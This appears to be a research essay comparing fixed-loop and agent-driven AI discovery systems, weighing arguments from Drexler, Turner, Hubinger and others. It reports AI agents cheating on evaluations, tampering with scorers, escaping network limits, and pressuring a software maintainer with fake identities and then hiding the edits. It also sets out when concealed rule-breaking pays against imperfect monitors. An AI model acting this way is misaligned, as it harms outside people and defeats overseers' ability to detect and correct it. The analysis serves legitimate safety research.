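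The gap between models can also be much smaller. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it tested for cheating on cybersecurity tasks cheated. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates from 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. These were older models on harder, more adversarial tasks, so the figures are not comparable with Gray Swan's. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI attributes much of the cheating to details of how developers train each model, not only to the model's ability. Some of the cheating may also be misunderstanding, since AISI found that models which acknowledged such actions often described them as allowed.

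### A case that reached people outside the task

In July 2026, agents in another AISI cybersecurity test acted against people outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in ten of 122 runs. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. This was resistance to correction, unlike anything in the DeepMind swarm, because it made the attack harder for people to notice and stop.

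The test conditions were unusually permissive. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, switched off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse, and not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe the task had no solution within its limits. AISI does not think this fully explains the behaviour, since the agent behaved the same way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed. The frequency also differed between models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, while AISI found them in one of 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

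It is not clear how far Mythos 5 understood that its targets were real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulation. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. A model can therefore recognise that an action is wrong when asked, yet still take that action during a task.

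XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better in follow-up tests, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the cause is improved training or the models' awareness of being tested. However, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra carried out these attacks more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

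## Arguments for and against the importance of location

Existing comparisons cannot settle whether the location of the search matters, because the two designs also differ in memory, file access and feedback. People have argued both sides on more general grounds, but mostly before automated discovery with language models existed. The numbered premises are therefore reconstructions of how each position would apply to these systems.

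### A narrow interface

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, objected to picturing highly capable AI as a single mind that pursues its own goals. He preferred to describe AI systems by what they do, which is broadly to provide services by performing tasks. *Comprehensive AI Services* quotes his view that agents are "a class of service-providing products" and are not necessary to drive progress. A developer could build an agent for a customer who wanted one, while research itself ran on systems that take in a task and return a result. For discovery systems, this is an argument for keeping the search in an outer loop.

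1. A fixed procedure can supply much of the optimization that hard tasks need.
2. Such a procedure affects the world only through its candidates, and an evaluator chosen in advance determines which of them survive.
3. The format of the candidates rules out most actions other than the task, and the evaluator gives no credit for the rest.

If these hold, a search in an outer loop can go wrong only through errors in the evaluator, while an agent that runs the search can also go wrong through any other action it can take.

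Circle packing shows that what a candidate can do depends on the interface. A solution is a list of 78 numbers (two coordinates and a radius for each of 26 circles), which cannot read a file or switch off an alert. But AlphaEvolve's candidates are programs that compute those numbers, and a program can do both unless a sandbox stops it. A fixed loop produced the GenProg candidate that deleted the answer files, so the second premise requires a sandbox as well as a fixed procedure.

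The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already raised the main objection in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He considers software meant only as a tool, which searches for a solution that meets some criterion. The solution may meet the criterion in a way nobody intended. The search itself may also cause harm, because a sufficiently sophisticated search has to plan its own work, including what data to gather and how to use its computers. A plan that would help the search succeed might begin with acquiring more computers and removing anyone who could interrupt it.

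A fixed loop does not prevent unintended solutions, such as the transaction schedules that left out 297 of 300 transactions. It does constrain the search process, because its rules for choosing parents and spending its budget stay the same during a run. AlphaEvolve's loop, for example, cannot start looking for more computers. A persistent agent, by contrast, plans its own work, and one of AgenticEvolve's agents went looking for the evaluator after an error message revealed its location.

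A defender of Drexler's position can therefore accept half of Bostrom's objection, keep the management of the search simple, and put the effort saved into the evaluator. This seems reasonable, but agents get better results on some tasks, so developers have a reason to let them manage the search anyway. The interface is also narrow only while the search runs. A scheduling program that a loop evolves for a data centre will later run there and affect much more than its score.

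### Dangerous plans from harmless systems

Yudkowsky thinks a dangerous plan is dangerous whoever finds it. In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, Veedrac extends this to a system that hardly searches at all. Veedrac imagines a language model with every feature that people find reassuring. It has no wants, remembers nothing between answers, and can do only about as much thinking as a person does in ten seconds. Its user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, it returns a short script that prompts a language model for ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code.

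The user decides not to run it, and Veedrac describes what might have happened otherwise. Some of the generated programs detect poor coordination among themselves and write improved versions of the script. One branch starts to record results in a database and shuts the others down. The programs around the model evolve although the model itself never changes, so a stateless proposer has in effect written its own outer loop.

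The argument behind the story has three steps.

1. What makes an answer to a broad question good is what happens when someone uses it.
2. For many broad goals, the most effective means are powerful ones, and a program that pursues the goal by itself is often the easiest of these to produce.
3. A system that is good enough at answering will therefore sometimes return such a program, even if it has no goals of its own.

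On this view, moving the search from an agent to a fixed loop changes little, because the danger comes from how good the outputs are.

The best objection is that a plan harms nobody if no system generates it or nobody carries it out, and that people can choose a search space that excludes it. A commenter under the post gave the example of measuring a piece of wood to the nearest atom. The equipment might be dangerous, but the output is a number on paper. Someone who replied, apparently Veedrac, agreed that this output is safe because its domain is too limited to contain anything dangerous, and said the same of Newton–Raphson, a standard routine for finding where a function equals zero. Optimization becomes dangerous when a system's domain is broad enough.

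This is a large concession to Drexler, since a narrow interface is one way to limit the domain. The remaining disagreement is about how much valuable work can be done through such an interface. The mathematical results of late 2026 suggest that much of it can, though proofs are unusual because people can benefit from them without implementing anything.

Having a model write a plan but not carry it out offers less protection now than it did when Veedrac wrote. One commenter predicted that somebody would build a tool that runs a model's code at the press of a button. Discovery systems of both designs now run such code hundreds or thousands of times in a session, usually before anyone has read it.

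Another commenter argued that planning and acting cannot be separated so neatly, because an agent has to keep thinking while it carries out a plan. If so, location matters because an agent can adjust when something goes wrong, which the story leaves out. The No-analysis run, for example, reached the training data by learning from its own failures. The reply is that each next action is also an output, so the quality of the outputs is still what matters. That may be true, but a system that receives the result of every step is much more likely to produce a good next one.

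*Agents are dangerous* adds that an agent doing a general-purpose search can consider anything in its model of the world. An agent working on a circle-packing problem can think about the file system, the evaluator and the engineer if it knows they exist. A fixed loop considers only candidate solutions, although the language model inside it may know as much as the agent.

### Graders that invite exploits

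In 2022 Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Drexler, arguing against any design in which one part proposes plans and another grades them.

1. A system that aims for high grades looks for whatever gets the highest grade.
2. Any grader that people can build will overrate some plans, and a strong enough search will reach them.
3. An agent that values the intended result has no reason to look for those plans, and some reason to avoid them.

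The external evaluator is the worse design because the grader has to withstand a strong search. Turner was about 95% confident that people will not train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent proposer, and about 90% confident of this even if the grader is reasonably smarter.

He illustrates the alternative with two imaginary children. One cares about doing whatever his mother would judge to be hard work, so he gains by finding ways to fool her. The other cares about working hard. When his friends start talking about a video game before school, he realises that listening would make him daydream in mathematics class, so he walks away. He compares a few plans and picks one that seems good, but he never searches for the plan that would seem best to him regardless of whether it works.

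The second child can still make mistakes. A correspondent imagined him reading about neuroscience and asking a friend to operate on his brain to make him more hard-working. Turner accepted this but replied that the child makes the mistake by accident instead of searching for it.

Turner's argument is about an agent's motives, and a fixed loop has none. But the loop keeps whatever scores highest, so it can select the same candidates as an agent motivated by high grades. Turner also accepts that the problem should be fairly mild when the proposer has only a few possible actions, which again favours narrow interfaces.

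One objection is that nobody can yet verify that an agent has suitable values. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (Baum, Binkytė and colleagues, 2026) explains why testing will not be enough. It compares two email agents under a rule against disclosing private messages. One never discloses them, and the other does so whenever it would close a deal and nobody would notice. In training episodes where the monitor would catch a disclosure, the two behave identically. Where the monitor would miss it, the second agent closes deals that the first one doesn't, and earns more reward. More tests cannot show what an agent does when its disclosures go uncaught, because any test that registers a disclosure has caught it. Tests can still expose a model that breaks the rule when it thinks nobody is watching, but passing them does not show that a model has suitable values, because it may have recognised the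 test.

A defender of Turner can reply that nobody can certify an evaluator either. Baum and colleagues see an important difference because a fixed program behaves the same whether or not someone is testing it, so people can look for its errors and rely on what they find. For the most important rules, they would remove the agent's option to break them, for example with a gate that holds every message to an unapproved recipient until a person decides. They leave the rest, such as whether a permitted message is misleading, to the agent's dispositions under continued oversight, so even critics who distrust an agent's values rely on them where no exact check applies.

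### Training is an outer loop too

A fixed procedure also produced the agent, although everyone so far has treated the fixed loop and the agent as alternatives. Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave the best-known account of this in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They describe training as an optimizer that adjusts a model until its behaviour scores well. The model may itself become what they call a mesa-optimizer, an optimizer that searches for ways to achieve its own objective. Because training scores only behaviour, this objective may differ from the one the developers intended. A mesa-optimizer that understood its situation might comply during training to keep its objective. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* applies a similar picture of nested optimization to firms and multicellular life.

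1. Training scores behaviour and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.
2. An agent's habits in its inner loop, including whether it looks for gaps in an evaluator, come largely from training.
3. The evaluators used in training also have errors.

On this view, comparing AlphaEvolve with CORAL means comparing two arrangements of loops. AlphaEvolve's language model was also trained, and the tendencies it learned in training affect every proposal it makes.

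*Norms at a Price* (Baum, Binkytė and Jahn, 2026) defends a weaker version that does not require a mesa-optimizer. It argues that a reward can teach a rule only as a penalty to be weighed against other gains. A large enough gain outweighs the penalty, and the model incurs it only when someone notices the violation. The paper uses an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober to explain what repeated training then selects for. If a sieve lets only small balls through, and all the small balls happen to be green, only green balls come out, but the sieve selects for size. Likewise, developers who train away every violation they detect are selecting for the absence of detected violations rather than for honesty, though the resulting models may be honest.

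### When breaking a rule pays

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, gives the condition in general terms. An agent earns reward for accomplishing its mission and loses some if an imperfect monitor detects a violation. Violating pays when it earns more expected reward, after penalties, than complying. Let R be the reward, s the chance of success when complying, v the chance of success when violating, d the chance of detection and F the penalty. Violating then pays if

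(v − s) × R > d × F.

Suppose the reward is 10 points, and the agent succeeds 20% of the time if it complies and 90% if it breaks the rule. Breaking the rule gains 7 points on average before penalties. With a penalty of 20 points, complying is the better choice only if the monitor catches more than 35% of violations.

| Situation | Complying earns | Violating earns |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty 20, monitor catches 25% | 2 | 9 − 5 = 4 |
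| Penalty 20, monitor catches 40% | 2 | 9 − 8 = 1 |
| Penalty 40, monitor catches 25% | 2 | 9 − 10 = −1 |
| Penalty 40, agent spends 1 point on hiding, monitor catches 5% | 2 | 9 − 1 − 2 = 6 |
| Penalty 20, monitor catches 40%, no honest solution exists | 0 | 9 − 8 = 1 |
| The same, but an honest report of failure earns 5 | 5 | 9 − 8 = 1 |

The fourth row is the most worrying. Doubling the penalty stops open violations, but an agent that hides still earns 6, only 1 point less than it would have earned by hiding under the old penalty. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) models a penalty as a form of selection and shows how it can favour hiding. On tasks that a system is not confident it can solve, the penalty replaces open cheating with concealed cheating if hiding reduces the system's reward by less than the penalty would and still earns more than honest work. Some experimental evidence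 supports this. Baum and colleagues cite a model, trained on tasks it could game, whose rate of concealed cheating rose from 4% to 19% when researchers told it that a classifier would review its transcripts.

Selection without any reasoning can produce a similar result. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models agents that leave copies according to how they perform. A share p of rounds rewards pursuing the task, the other rounds reward restraint, and all agents face the same kind of round at once. If the wrong choice leaves no copies, the fastest-growing line pursues the task with probability p, so with p = 90% it holds back a tenth of the time. Now let an agent that violates keep a fraction η of its copies. If it pursues the task with probability f, its line grows in the long run at a rate that depends on

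p × ln f + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f × (1 − η)).

Once η reaches 1 − p, this is highest at f = 1. When p = 90%, for example, agents do best by never holding back, even if a violation leaves them only 10% of their copies. A light penalty in an evolutionary loop could have a similar effect, which is a reason to reject invalid candidates outright.

The economists Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, are more optimistic about penalties. Developers write the agent's objective, so they can make a penalty as large as they like. In the example, a check that catches only 1% of violations is enough if the penalty is 1,000 points, because the expected loss of 10 points exceeds the gain of 7. But this works for every type of agent only if evidence of the violation survives attempts to hide it and the agent cannot know in advance whether it will be audited.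 If agents can easily erase the evidence, no penalty deters all of them. Baum and colleagues would add that a deployed agent may face gains far larger than any its training accounted for.

A stronger objection to the whole position is that a shared origin doesn't make two designs equivalent. Researchers can hold the trained model fixed and move the search, as Peng and colleagues partly did when they took away an agent's experiments. A defender can answer that this comparison isn't neutral either. If developers trained a model mostly as an agent with files and tests, running it as a stateless proposer removes the conditions in which it learned its habits. Repeating the comparison with versions of one model from before and after agent training would help show how much this matters.

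Training also affects models differently. Højmark and colleagues found that reward-seeking grew during a version of o3's training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (December 2026) tried to reproduce this with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. This is evidence against a general tendency to seek reward, but not against the condition for when a violation is advantageous, because that condition does not concern what a model represents.

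### Four variables that could explain the differences

Location may have no effect of its own. On this explanation, circumvention depends on four other factors, and designs differ in circumvention only because they usually differ in some of those factors.

Vesper's agents could change the evaluation code, but OpenEvolve's model could not. In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, Carlsmith (2025) thinks the main difficulty with restricting options is that advanced systems may use strategies people would not think of. A list of what a system can reach may therefore be incomplete.

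Cheating may depend on whether an agent knows that an exploit exists, how to use it and whether anyone objects. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, all with the same design, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

If the ranking had counted the scheduled transactions, the transaction exploit would not have been possible. Awarding points for an honest report of failure reverses the result in the last row of the table above.

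**Model disposition.** *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave seven models coding tasks in which a test contradicted the specification. Two Claude models followed the specification without being told to, while the other five cheated in 88% of the matching episodes.

When the researchers in that experiment added one sentence about which instruction took priority, none of the five models cheated in 280 episodes, and in 279 of them the agent left the test failing and reported the conflict. The models were therefore able and willing to act honestly once they knew what the user wanted. Their behaviour under the original wording came from a disposition to resolve doubt in favour of the measured goal.

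An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 involved all four variables. The company had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills. Baum and colleagues report that about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board to work out how to trick or tamper with the scorer, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to learn how the scorer worked.

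- Reach: the agents got past their network restrictions, and the message board connected agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another.
- Knowledge: Gans and Holden explain that the published description of the test led agents to expect a check on how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI's grader made no such check.
- Ranking: only a correct answer earned credit, and stopping earned nothing. The agents expected to lose at most the credit for the task, so trying something unauthorised was never worse than giving up. An estimated 30% to 40% of the targets had no solution of the intended kind.
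- Disposition: about 95% of the agents later involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. Many recognised that the attack was outside the task, but this rarely changed what they did.

A stateless proposer in a sandbox could not have done any of this. According to the four-variable explanation, the reason is the sandbox and the lack of memory, so an equally confined agent would also have done no harm outside the test.

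The best objection to explaining circumvention by access and knowledge rather than location is that the design often determines both. A developer who switches from a fixed loop to an agent normally also gives it files, tools and a memory, so location may still cause circumvention indirectly. The explanation also risks becoming impossible to refute. An agent's main advantage is that it can choose its next experiment based on the last one, and if every effect of this counts as "knowledge", no result could show that location matters. A fair test has to give both designs the same record of past results and attribute any remaining difference to location.

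### What each position predicts

| Position | Prediction | A result that fits | A result that fits less well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler | A fixed loop with a narrow interface produces scorer exploits and little else | No function that LLM-SR stored tried to reach hidden data | A GenProg candidate deleted the answer files |
| Yudkowsky and Veedrac | Stronger search in a broad domain brings more circumvention, whatever the design | In Vesper, only the stronger model produced impossible scores | The same model produced none in OpenEvolve |
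| Turner | A fixed loop keeps any exploit that outscores honest work, while an agent may refuse it | 24 of the 38 agents that noticed the Lean grader's flaw objected to it | Fixed loops produced no exploits where the evaluator validated the output |
| Hubinger and Baum | Circumvention depends on what training rewarded, and is most common where honest work fails | Cheating rates on Gray Swan's tests differ almost 80-fold between models | One model with one training history behaved differently in Vesper and OpenEvolve |
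| Four variables | Differences between designs shrink as the variables become equal | AgenticEvolve's agents, which had the training data, made fewer serious attempts to get data than agents without it | No experiment has made all four equal |

Defenders of the position could explain most of the results that seem to count against it. GenProg's candidates could delete files, so their interface was not narrow. Vesper's agents could open the evaluation code, so the domain was broader for them than for OpenEvolve's model, as Veedrac's argument requires. Turner could say that a circle-packing evaluator checks something so simple that it has almost no errors to find. These replies are plausible, but two of the three explain a difference by what the search could reach, as the four-variable explanation does.

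The experiment proposed earlier, with the same model, tools and history in both designs, would distinguish these positions better. If Drexler is right, there should be fewer attempts on the decoy file and the alert when a fixed program runs the search. If Turner is right, the fixed program should submit more exploits of the planted error than the agent does, provided that the agent has fairly good values. If Hubinger and Baum are right, replacing the model should change the results more than moving the search does, and attempts should become more frequent when the task has no honest solution.

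Yudkowsky's position and the four-variable explanation both predict similar circumvention rates in the two designs. To distinguish them, the researchers could close every route the systems had used and repeat the experiment with a stronger model. If limits on reach, knowledge and ranking are what matter, closing those routes should keep the rates low. Yudkowsky would expect the stronger model to find new routes.
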